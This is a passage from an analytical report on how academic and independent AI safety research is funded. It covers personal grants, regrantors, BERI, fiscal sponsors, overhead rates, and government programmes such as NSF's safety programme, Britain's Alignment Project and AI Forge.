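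Smaller grants supplemented the income of students who already had funding. One Oxford student with a stipend of £15,000 a year got $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a PhD. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would buy a student like this 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, or $50 to $200 an hour. He would have been very happy to pay $50 an hour for a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200. The student expected to spend the money on things like home office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaning service. A university research office would be unlikely to approve a cleaner as a direct cost.

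A personal grant can also free a student from paid work. Joel Becker, an economics PhD student at New York University, got $42,000 to replace three years of teaching pay. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024), Gabriel Mukobi got $40,680 for nine months of tuition during a master's degree at Stanford. He reported that the grant let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He finished in March instead of June and did not need the full amount.

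### Professors

A personal grant is much less useful to a salaried professor. The Long-Term Future Fund generally expected grantees to work full-time on their projects, but many universities limit professors' outside work to about a day a week and require them to report it. American professors on nine-month salaries might take a stipend for the summer if their university's rules on outside income allow it. A personal grant is not an option with AISI, whose lead applicants must be employees of the host institution.

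Hiring is a bigger obstacle, because a professor who wanted to pay a postdoc from a personal grant would have to become a private employer. The postdoc would have no university appointment, and so might have no desk, library access or help with a visa. The department would get no overhead, and the grant would not count toward its research income, so the head of department would have little reason to reduce the professor's teaching.

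The Long-Term Future Fund did support professors' research, including $200,000 for PhD students and computing in David Krueger's new group at Cambridge. Krueger had received his faculty offer after many scholarship deadlines had passed, and the laboratory he was joining had only about two graphics processors per student. The fund left the money unrestricted so that he could make quick offers to students considering other places. Gleave accepted the risk that Krueger might use it for a student the fund would not have chosen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was expected to share the cost, and the first $120,000 of anything it gave Krueger would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund.

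The fund listed Krueger, not Cambridge, as the grantee. But universities usually administer PhD places and laboratory computers, so a person's name on a list of grants does not show who held the money.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, got $71,500 to improve a free online course on the economics of advanced AI. His budget covered his own time, a graduate assistant, video editing, guest lecturers and support from the university. A professor could pay some of those costs privately, since a video editor can send an invoice. Paying the graduate assistant that way would be harder, because universities usually pay their own students through payroll.

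### FAR.AI and other regrantors

A regrantor takes a large sum from one funder and makes smaller grants with it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy for this purpose. According to FAR.AI's undated *Grantmaking*, it supports both academics and independent researchers, and its grantees include:

- Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, for work on attacks such as data poisoning and model stealing
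- Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara, for automated testing of language models' alignment
- Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland, for making alignment harder to undo
- Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, for explaining the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess

The large funder signs one agreement with the regrantor, which chooses the researchers and signs a separate agreement for each grant. If the grant agreement is with a university, very little changes for the PI. A university official still has to sign, the university still employs the staff, and the university and the regrantor still have to agree on overhead. If the agreement is with the researcher, it has the same problems as any personal grant.

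The main benefit is that someone else evaluates the small grants. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate. At that rate, spending $12 million in grants of $20,000 would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Larger grants would take fewer hours per dollar, but the work is still considerable. FAR.AI itself has too little capacity for open applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, though it plans to issue public calls.

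The Long-Term Future Fund was partly a regrantor too, since Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of its money in 2022. An academic rejected by one of these bodies may therefore have applied for money from the same source that funds another, where the people making the decisions have different views.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that hires staff and makes purchases for university research groups. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. A principal investigator (PI) who works with BERI can ask it to hire an engineer, for example. BERI signs the contract and pays the engineer, while the PI directs the research.

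BERI's speed comes from being outside the university. Bernath, writing as sawyer (2022), gave examples of its work in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*: hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying contractors abroad, and buying from a supplier the university does not support. In its 2017 grant proposal, BERI also pointed out that a small charity could try several contractors on short jobs before offering one a longer engagement. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted a similar argument and gave the new charity $14,838 (*March 2017*, 2017), less than the $50,000 Critch had asked for.

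These jobs can be small. In April 2026, BERI was recruiting a research assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics laboratory at Princeton, for 10 hours a week at $35–50 an hour. The first term was six months, so pay would total between $9,100 and $13,000. A university could create such a post, but the paperwork would be out of proportion to the salary.

In its 2023 call for new groups, BERI offered its services free, with donors covering the cost. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, though some of this was for collaborations with other organisations. Open Philanthropy later gave $70,000 so that BERI could take on more university groups in 2024.

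Donors also pay BERI for particular projects. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $48,000 for two research engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who would run machine learning experiments with its students. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for summer fellowships with a Stanford programme on existential risk (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, 2022). A separate $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for the same programme included some of BERI's core expenses. BERI's service can thus be free to the PI while using donors' money that might have gone to research.

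Besides the Berkeley center, BERI has worked with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, according to its *Mission* (2021). It had 14 university collaborations in early 2022. By April 2026 it counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of a collaboration.

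A survey from January 2022 gives some evidence that BERI's help matters. BERI sent it to 58 people it had worked with, and 28 answered anonymously. On average, they thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, that another 54% would have been slower or taken more effort, and that BERI had hindered 1%. The 35% is probably too high, because people who like a free service are more likely to answer its survey and nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. The 54% is easier to believe, because a PI knows how long the university takes to hire someone.

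One respondent lost BERI's support after leaving an organisation and had to move the project's administration elsewhere. An outside employer therefore makes changing universities easier only if its own eligibility rules allow the move.

### Fiscal sponsors

BERI helps groups that already belong to a university. A fiscal sponsor can take on a project that has no institution by extending its own legal and tax-exempt status to it (Castells Carrión, *As Fiscal Hosting Expands, What Philanthropy Should Know*, 2026). The project can then receive charitable grants without setting up a charity.

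Fiscal sponsorship has two common forms. In comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the staff and is legally responsible for what they do. CS&S's *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* describes this form. In the other form, the project stays legally separate, and the sponsor receives donations for it and passes them on as grants. The project's leaders have to employ any staff themselves.

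The Long-Term Future Fund made some of its grants through sponsors. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $121,575 through a sponsor called Ashgro. His stipend was $71,000, and most of the rest went to contractors. FAR.AI administered a $40,000 grant to two researchers who wanted to turn their online posts into a conference paper. The fund's own fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, which it was preparing to leave when Zhang and colleagues wrote their report.

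Sponsors charge for the service. *Fiscal Sponsorship* lists Educopia's fees for projects that join after June 2026. Educopia accepts projects with at least $150,000 of annual revenue. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, charges less and has a lower minimum of $100,000 in annual spending. That sponsor has hosted a research partnership with a team in Oxford. The table compares these fees with a university's overhead under a 10% cap, for a $550,000 grant.

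| Who administers the grant | Charge | Left for the project |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety sponsor | About 7% of spending | About $514,000 |
| University | 10% of direct costs | $500,000 |
| Educopia, passing the money on | 10% of revenue | $495,000 |
| Educopia, with the project as part of it | 15% of revenue | $467,500 |

A university is better value than a sponsor if the project needs an office, a library or a computing cluster, because a sponsor's fee mainly covers accounting, payroll and legal work. A small team that works from home may well prefer a sponsor.

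### Jobs with less protection

People who are not on the university's payroll usually have less security. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that its stipends often offered less security than full-time employment, and a contractor may have no sick pay or paid leave. The Princeton assistant's post was likely to continue after six months, but only if the laboratory raised more money.

Most postdocs also lack job security because they have fixed-term contracts, but they generally have health insurance and a personnel office to complain to. Comprehensive sponsorship comes closer to this than a personal grant does, because the staff have an employer. A funder that pays individuals can raise the stipend to cover insurance, but this doesn't help someone who needs advice when a project goes badly.

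Independent researchers also have to find the supervision and support that a university would otherwise provide. Gleave set a fairly high standard for long independent projects because he thought few people do good research in isolation. He supported a year of independent work by Adam Shimi partly because Shimi already had a PhD and an established researcher was giving him about an hour of guidance a week. The managers who funded Mukobi thought that a master's student has more social support and better mental health safeguards than an independent researcher. A student with a personal grant keeps much of that university support.

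### Paying for administration twice

An outside organisation can duplicate work that the university already does. Suppose a funder gives $550,000 to a sponsor that keeps 10% and passes the rest to a university, which adds 10% overhead to its direct costs. The sponsor keeps $55,000, the university gets $45,000 of overhead, and $450,000 remains for research. If the funder had paid the university directly, $500,000 would have remained for research.

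That chain makes sense only if the sponsor or regrantor does something the funder can't, such as finding good small projects. The case for using BERI is stronger, because it takes on tasks that the university would do slowly or not at all, and spreads its staff costs over many groups. Moving a hire to BERI can also reduce the university's shortfall. In the earlier example, unpaid overhead was 45 cents per dollar of salary, so moving a $60,000 engineer off the university's payroll would reduce the shortfall by $27,000. If the engineer still uses a desk on campus, though, the university still bears some of the overhead and receives nothing toward it.

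Relying on a small charity also carries risk. In 2026, BERI advertised for a deputy director who was expected to take over the organisation eventually. BERI said the job combined what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation, including accounting, contracts and compliance in several countries. If such a charity lost one or two people at a bad time, contractors for many research groups could go unpaid.

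### Avoiding the university's rules

BERI advertised services "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", and Open Philanthropy repeated the phrase when it explained its grant. Some of the university rules that can make services difficult to obtain also protect people. Advertising a job openly gives strangers a chance at it, whereas an assistant hired at two days' notice has probably not competed with anyone. A purchasing office can also stop a professor from buying from a relative.

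Critics usually reply that much of the delay protects nobody. Gooen used BERI to pay contractors for a forecasting website and was confident he could not have done so otherwise. He suspected that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive funding policies. Rules written for large public contracts don't suit a monthly software subscription, and a private donor may be willing to let a charity apply simpler ones.

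A PI who uses an outside organisation must still follow some university rules. A professor who runs an experiment on volunteers will usually need the ethics board's approval, even if BERI pays the volunteers. An engineer on BERI's payroll who wants to use the university's cluster needs an account from the university, which can set conditions. Conflicts of interest are easier to miss, because the university may never see the contract. A PI who wants to hire a former student or a friend through an outside organisation should tell the department first.

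*Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship* (Zettas, Ely and Andersson, 2026) recommends that fiscal sponsors voluntarily disclose more about their work, and that foundations train their staff and update their guidelines for sponsored projects. For AI safety grants, it would help to publish who holds the money and who employs the staff alongside the researcher's name.

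## Government programmes for alignment research

A professor with a government grant has fewer of these problems, because universities designed their accounting and contracts around public funders. American federal agencies pay the negotiated overhead rate, so the department has no shortfall to cover. Awards often last three to five years, long enough for most of a PhD. The university routinely signs the agreement and employs the staff.

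Government grants also carry academic prestige, because other researchers review the proposals and promotion committees know how hard the awards are to win. An assistant professor with a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for alignment research can cite it as evidence that people outside the AI safety community take the subject seriously. A grant from a small philanthropic fund may need more explaining, however competitive it was.

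Governments have offered very little money specifically for alignment. A professor can submit an alignment project to a general scheme, such as NSF's five-year CAREER awards for junior faculty, where it competes with proposals from the rest of computer science. NSF planned to spend $10 million a year on its AI safety programme, about 0.1% of the agency's budget. Britain's Alignment Project has awarded £27 million, part of it from companies and philanthropies.

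### The National Science Foundation

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away. The announcement followed a year of negotiation, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The agency planned to spend $20 million on proposals from two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, offered two sizes of award:

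| | Foundation projects | Synergy projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1.5 million |
| Length | Up to three years | Up to four years |
| Awards at each deadline | Up to five | Up to four |

NSF set no cap on overhead, so universities could charge their negotiated rates. It also prohibited them from volunteering their own money, which kept rich universities from making their proposals more attractive by offering to cover some of the cost.

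The budget limits included overhead, however, so the higher rate helped the university but not the laboratory. At a 55% rate with no exclusions, an $800,000 award would leave about $516,000 for direct costs, or $172,000 a year for three years, enough to support one postdoc and one PhD student at the costs used earlier. A philanthropic grant of the same size, with overhead at 10% of direct costs, would leave about $727,000 for direct costs.

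### What Open Philanthropy conceded

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the planned total, which NSF would pass on to research projects. Open Philanthropy's policy limited overhead at universities to 10%, but NSF's call for proposals set no limit and made no exception for awards that used Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy therefore appears to have accepted full overhead on its contribution.

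The concession could have raised overhead on the $5 million from about $455,000, under Open Philanthropy's cap, to about $1.77 million, if NSF spread the money evenly over awards that charged 55% with no exclusions. It is not known whether NSF did so. The agency could have used the philanthropic share for direct costs only, or kept some of it to run the programme. It is also unclear how much of the year's negotiation concerned overhead.

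Open Philanthropy also left the award decisions to NSF. NSF's partners could observe the review and read panel summaries and anonymised reviews, and NSF would share grantees' annual reports with them. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

The partnership may still have been a good bargain for Open Philanthropy. Under its own overhead cap, Open Philanthropy could have bought about $4.5 million of research with its $5 million. The planned $20 million would buy about $12.9 million of research at a 55% overhead rate. The partnership was therefore a better use of Open Philanthropy's money if at least 35% of the programme's research was as useful to it as the work it would have funded itself. This assumes that NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on something unrelated to safety. The LessWrong post called Open Philanthropy's support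 "essential to creating this opportunity", though a public thank-you to a donor is weak evidence of what NSF would have done alone.

Whether the programme reached 35% depends on how broadly one defines AI safety. In June 2024 NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million (Cooper, 2024). Going by NSF's summaries, only two are specifically about generative AI. The others include a monitor for self-driving cars and home robots, stress tests for autonomous vehicle software, and control systems for electricity networks. If all the projects received equal funding, the two on generative AI would account for 18% of the money. Adding the project on detecting unfamiliar data and one of those on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would bring the share to 36%.

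The call's requirements help explain this mix. Every proposal had to define the safety of a whole system precisely and explain how the researchers would establish it with mathematics or rigorous experiments. Specifying everything a chatbot should never do is much harder than specifying how far a car must stay from pedestrians. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which probably ruled out much work on jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards.

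A further exclusion covered projects that would improve safety mainly by raising a system's ordinary performance. According to the LessWrong post, this ruled out research that would greatly advance AI capabilities. One commenter read the exclusion more narrowly and thought it might still allow tools more useful for building capable systems than for making them safe.

The programme took no proposals after the second deadline, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now marked "Archived". Universities applying to a similar call in 2025 would have been less certain about overhead. From May of that year, NSF put a clause in new university awards that would have applied its 15% cap to the entire award if a court later allowed it. NSF withdrew the clause on 1 September 2026 (NSF, 2026). The agency now accepts negotiated rates unless a call sets a limit, so a future partnership with a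 philanthropy might be able to agree on a lower rate.

### AISI's Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project deals with alignment more directly. AISI launched it in July 2025 with a coalition of partners and just over £15 million. By the time AISI announced the first grants in early 2026, new partners had joined and the total had risen to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

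| | At the launch | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research institutes | AISI, UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

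The government's involvement could make it easier for a university to accept company money. MIT and Stanford, for example, refuse to subsidise overhead on awards from companies. If OpenAI's money reaches a university under a grant agreement with AISI, the finance office will probably apply the rules for public funders, because it is dealing with a government department.

The project covers 100% of the costs it accepts, whereas UKRI normally pays 80%. Applicants had three options for overhead, according to the UK AI Security Institute's cost guidance:

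- Claim no overhead.
- Claim 20% of labour costs, with no further documents.
- Calculate the organisation's actual overhead, which AISI reviews if the application succeeds.

AISI told applicants that it could process the 20% option much faster. Only the host institution can claim overhead, so a partner university gets none.

Most PhD students cannot lead a project because the host must employ the lead applicant, but they can collaborate on one. Independent researchers can apply, and AISI may find an organisation to receive the money. The agreement ends if the lead applicant changes universities, which is a serious risk for postdocs applying for faculty jobs.

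The UK AI Security Institute typically does not negotiate the funding agreement with host institutions. The university owns any intellectual property from the project but must give the funders a free worldwide licence that they can pass on to others. The institute said it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case. An academic would want to settle these restrictions before hiring a student whose thesis depends on the results.

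Demand far exceeded the money available. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had told applicants that they could revise unsuccessful proposals for later rounds, but it no longer expects to hold the round it had promised for summer 2026. Besides the Challenge Fund, AISI has run a programme on risks to wider society, which funded 20 projects.

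### AI Forge

The newest American programme, AI Forge, is for national security. NSF developed it with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and a government AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to NSF's announcement, the programme began with 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability (understanding why a system behaves as it does), control (keeping it within limits) and adversarial robustness (withstanding attacks).

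Much of this overlaps with alignment. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle. Three of them could have come from a philanthropic safety funder: controlling AI systems that carry out research on their own, checking that an agent remains steerable when its objectives change, and verifying scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise.

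DARPA originally described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, and expected to make several awards annually. According to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, the first cycle had a limit of $1.5 million including overhead, and each award lasts 12 months. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately, and the cost of computing does not count towards the limit.

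Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the programme and gives the chosen universities subcontracts. A council makes the selection after teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". The eligibility rules are strict:

- Only US universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories cannot take part even as partners.
- Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge.
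- The PI must be a US citizen or permanent resident and give at least 20% of their working time to the project.
- Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a separate form and identification documents.

An assistant professor on an H-1B work visa could therefore do the technical work but not lead the project. The one-abstract limit most restricts universities with several safety groups, because only one group can lead a bid in each cycle. The others can still join another university's bid.

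The award is also difficult to spend in a year. At $90,000 per postdoc plus 55% overhead, $1.5 million would pay for almost eleven postdocs for 12 months, far more than a new professor could recruit in time.

The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The programme's website lists 129 participating universities but no active projects. The organisers planned to publish the next schedule on 23 October 2026 and expect a new call about every six months.

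### ARIA, Canada and the European Union

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, started its Safeguarded AI programme with a budget of £59 million. The programme looked for ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Its aim is narrower than the Alignment Project's, so it suits specialists in formal proof better than most machine learning researchers.

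ARIA (2026) also offers three ways to claim overhead. The simplest pays 25% of labour costs plus 5% of all other costs, without further justification. An organisation can instead use its own calculated rate or full economic costing, and ARIA may challenge either figure. ARIA's equipment rules are more generous than AISI's. ARIA may pay the full price of a server that will last about as long as the project, or part of the price if the server will be useful for much longer.

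Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR runs the institute's research programme for academics, and both organisations joined the Alignment Project, a British-led fund. A Canadian professor could therefore seek money from that fund as well as from Canadian sources.

The European Union mostly supports academic research through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, which is also open to universities in Britain. A typical research grant covers direct costs in full and adds a flat 25% of those costs, excluding subcontracts, for overhead. An alignment researcher can also apply to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists in any subject for up to five years. An ERC Starting Grant of €1.5 million leaves €1.2 million for direct costs after overhead, or €240,000 a year over five years.

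ERC grants solve two of the problems described in earlier sections. They last five years, which is long enough for a whole PhD, and a PI who moves can normally take the grant to another eligible institution. But the ERC does not reserve money for alignment, so a proposal has to persuade a panel of general computer scientists.

### How much overhead each funder pays

Suppose a project has £300,000 of direct costs. The table shows the overhead each funder would pay if £200,000 of that were labour, and what it would pay if only £100,000 were labour and the rest went on cloud computing.

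| Funder's terms | Overhead with £200,000 of labour | Overhead with £100,000 of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 10% of direct costs | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| AISI, 20% of labour | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| ARIA, 25% of labour and 5% of other costs | £55,000 | £35,000 |
| European Union, 25% of direct costs | £75,000 | £75,000 |
| US federal agency, 55% with no exclusions | £165,000 | £165,000 |

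AISI's simple option pays more overhead than a 10% philanthropic cap allows only if labour is more than half of direct costs. A group that spends most of its grant on rented processors would therefore get less overhead from the British government than from Coefficient Giving. ARIA's simple option always pays more than AISI's, by 5% of direct costs, or £15,000 in this example.

British universities have much more to gain from calculating their actual overhead. If the £200,000 is spent on postdocs at £55,000 each, it employs about 3.6. Their overhead would be roughly £236,000 at the lower-quartile charges from the first section. UKRI would pay 80% of the resulting full economic cost of £536,000, or about £429,000. Under AISI's 20% option, the whole grant would be £340,000.

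A university that chose AISI's simple option to save time could therefore receive £89,000 less than under an ordinary UKRI grant. It would receive more than under UKRI if it calculated its overhead and AISI accepted the full amount. But AISI reviews whether the figure is appropriate, so the PI can't count on the full amount when drafting the budget.

The American figure is a maximum, because most projects have some costs that are excluded from the overhead calculation. If a fifth of direct costs went on tuition or large equipment, overhead at 55% would be £132,000, still more than four times what a 10% cap allows.

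### Slow decisions and broad topics

NSF pays higher overhead but takes longer to decide. It aims to answer within six months of the deadline, and its safety programme had only two deadlines. A PI who had an idea in June 2023, just after the first deadline, would have had to wait until January 2024 to apply and could have expected an answer by that July, 13 months after the idea. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal.

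Governments can be faster than that. AISI planned to give final decisions eight to ten weeks after the deadline for initial applications. To meet that schedule, it planned to finish the first stage of review eight days after the deadline, and it gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. NSF sends every applicant the reviewers' comments, which a professor can use to improve the next proposal and which may be worth a few months' wait for someone with a permanent job.

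Before NSF opened its programme, some people in AI safety feared that it would attract academics who relabelled their existing work. They also expected the reviewers to have excellent credentials but little knowledge of AI safety. Several of the funded projects would fit in an ordinary robotics or control engineering programme, which gives these concerns some support.

But a broad call can bring in researchers who would never apply to a specialist philanthropy, and some methods for making robots reliable may also work for language models. It would be more worrying if public money displaced narrower grants, but philanthropies supplied most of the field's funding in 2024 and could still pay for the work that NSF's reviewers overlooked. A programme that concentrated on alignment from the start, as AISI's did, avoids much of the problem.

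### National priorities

National priorities can shape the research in programmes such as AI Forge, whose sponsors include the armed forces. The sponsors will revisit the challenges every six months, so a professor interested in control for its own sake may find that the next list emphasises something else. Some academics will also object to military funding on principle.

The White House budget office's proposed grant rule, which Congress has blocked until 11 December 2026, would make all grants depend more on government policy. Agencies could end an award in the "national interest" as they judged it at the time, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OMB proposes significant revisions to the Uniform Guidance for grants and agreements*. COGR, AAU and APLU point out that grants could pay for conference attendance only with the agency's express approval. This would be especially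 inconvenient in machine learning, where researchers publish most of their important papers at conferences.

Federal awards have become less secure. NSF terminated more than a thousand existing grants in spring 2025, many of them on diversity or misinformation. The terminations did not target alignment research, and the administration favours research on interpretability and control in its AI plan. But the next government may have different priorities, and a philanthropy with a long-standing interest in AI safety may be a steadier funder.

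### Programmes that end

Government programmes for alignment have so far been short-lived. NSF's programme accepted proposals at two deadlines and AISI's at one. A long award gives recipients some protection if a programme ends, because they don't need new funding until the award runs out. A professor with a four-year NSF grant could ignore the programme's archiving for most of that time, while one with a one-year AISI grant had to start looking for new funding almost immediately.

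## Which academics took safety funding

Overhead caps, short grants and personal grants all cause trouble for universities, but they may still have little effect on who does AI safety research. The argument that they matter combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Funders' terms conflict with university practice | The two sets of rules |
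| The conflict deters some academics | Academics who declined, delayed or never applied because of the terms |
| Deterrence changes which academics get funded | Applicants and winners under different terms, for otherwise similar grants |

The published rules are enough to establish the conflict. Evidence that it deterred academics from applying has to come from academics or from funders' records, because lists of awards don't include professors who read a call for proposals and decided not to apply.

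Grant terms could also deter many academics without changing which kinds win funding, provided the terms deter all kinds about equally. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants. If its terms had driven away another 80 applicants, spread evenly across fields, universities and career stages, AISI would probably have funded much the same kinds of people.

### What the frictions should do

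An overhead cap doesn't reduce the money for a laboratory's direct costs, so a principal investigator has little reason to mind it until the university objects. Caps should therefore have more effect on which universities win grants than on which professors within a university win them. Winners should be concentrated at universities that readily accept low overhead rates, as Illinois does, or that can afford to cover the shortfall, as MIT can.

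Established laboratories should be more likely to get short grants, because they already have staff to do the work. Personal grants should go mostly to students and independent researchers, who don't need a university to employ their staff. Researchers in fields that a government agency already supports should have an advantage in its programmes, because its reviewers come from those fields and its calls for proposals use their vocabulary.

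### NSF's first awards

The 11 projects in NSF's first round fit the prediction about government programmes well. The fields in the table are a rough classification from the agency's short summaries.

| Aim of the project | Host | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor robots and self-driving cars, and intervene when necessary | Princeton | Robotics |
| Stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic scenarios | Virginia | Robotics |
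| Help autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and obstacles | Illinois, South Carolina | Control |
| Balance safety against data collection in unknown environments | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Control |
| Keep power systems safe during rare events | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Control |
| Assess the safety of autonomous systems that learn | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Verification |
| Give reinforcement learning precise safety guarantees | Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning, formal methods |
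| Build safe systems that learn the whole range of possible rewards, not just the average | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning |
| Detect data unlike the data a system trained on | Wisconsin–Madison | Machine learning |
| Guarantee that generative AI keeps to its intended behaviour | Harvard | Generative AI |
| Check the safety of AI programs that generate sequences | UCLA, Illinois | Generative AI |

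Six of the 11 deal with robots, vehicles, power networks or other autonomous systems, and two more with reinforcement learning. Engineers in these fields were writing proofs about machine safety long before chatbots existed. NSF's call required that kind of proof or rigorous testing, so its wording may explain the result better than the reviewers' preferences do.

A robotics project can still be alignment research. In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) recalled working on alignment at Berkeley "initially through robotics because robots needed to be aligned". Some NSF winners may have had similar motives, but the summaries are too short to tell.

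### Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards

Open Philanthropy's 2022 funding round for academics is a useful comparison with NSF's awards, which had no 10% cap on overhead like Open Philanthropy's. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports a total of $16.6 million and lists 24 recipients. Eight worked on making AI truthful and honest, seven on better ways to use human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring and forecasting risks, and one on something else.

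| | NSF's first round | Open Philanthropy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Negotiated rate | 10% of direct costs |
| Total | $10.9 million | $16.6 million |
| US universities named | 15 | 16 |
| Public universities among them | 12 | 7 |

If public universities find it harder to cover unpaid overhead, a cap should produce a difference like this. But the lists are short, and large public universities are also strong in the kinds of engineering that NSF's call favoured.

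Princeton, Michigan, Berkeley and Illinois appear on both lists, so we can compare projects within the same university. Princeton's NSF project was a monitor for robots, while Open Philanthropy supported Ruth Fong's interpretability research there. Michigan's NSF team worked on reinforcement learning, while Michael Wellman's philanthropic grant was for measuring or forecasting risks. Colleagues at one university face much the same overhead rules, so their projects probably differ because of what each funder wanted studied.

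The cap did not exclude universities with strict overhead policies. MIT and Michigan both had recipients in the 2022 round, although both refused to go below their federal overhead rates, according to the analysis that NIH cited in 2025. Open Philanthropy also lists a 2025 grant of $3.6 million to MIT for research on AI trends and impacts. If the usual cap applied and all the direct costs were subject to MIT's 62% rate, the grant left about $1.7 million of overhead unpaid.

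Harvard and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which required 15% and 20%, are not among the 2022 recipients. That fits the prediction, but only 16 American universities are named, so the two absences could easily be chance.

The 2022 list is also some evidence that established researchers do well at winning grants. Surya Ganguli of Stanford won one in that round and another from the Alignment Project four years later. But David Krueger also won a grant in the 2022 round, when he had only recently set up his group at Cambridge.

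### The Alignment Project's awards

The Alignment Project drew from a much wider range of fields. AISI funded fewer than 8% of the applications it received, but 59% of those it shortlisted.

Applications came from 42 countries but the winners from only eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This need not reflect a strong preference for certain countries, because at the average success rate, a country that sent five applications would expect less than half a grant.

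AISI and the winners' own institutions have described six of the projects in some detail:

| Project | Who leads it | Field | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and incentives for controlling AI | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economics | Yale, MIT |
| A more predictable way to train AI models | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Physics | Stanford |
| A mathematical model of how training can produce misaligned AI | Benjamin Van Roy | Management science | Stanford |
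| The data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences | John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics, electrical engineering | Stanford |
| AI models' ability to detect that they are being tested | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Machine learning | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Germany |
| "Scientist AI", designed to be safe and easy to inspect | LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | Nonprofit |

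The six are not a representative sample. AISI chose three to illustrate the range of the programme, and the other three are known because their hosts publicised them. Stanford MS&E publicised Van Roy and Duchi's projects in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, so Stanford's large share of the table partly reflects an active news page.

Even so, they differ greatly from NSF's list. Bergemann and Morris study how rules and information shape people's behaviour, and plan to examine what happens when a designer can make an AI system forget. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make models easier to steer towards safer behaviour. OpenAI adds computational complexity, cognitive science and cryptography to the fund's fields.

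The UK AI Security Institute organised its research agenda as "a set of discipline-specific questions" and told readers to go directly to their own subject. An economist could find a problem in familiar terms without first reading the alignment literature. The prediction that government money stays close to an agency's usual fields holds in one sense, because alignment is the institute's own priority, but the institute deliberately looked for people from other fields.

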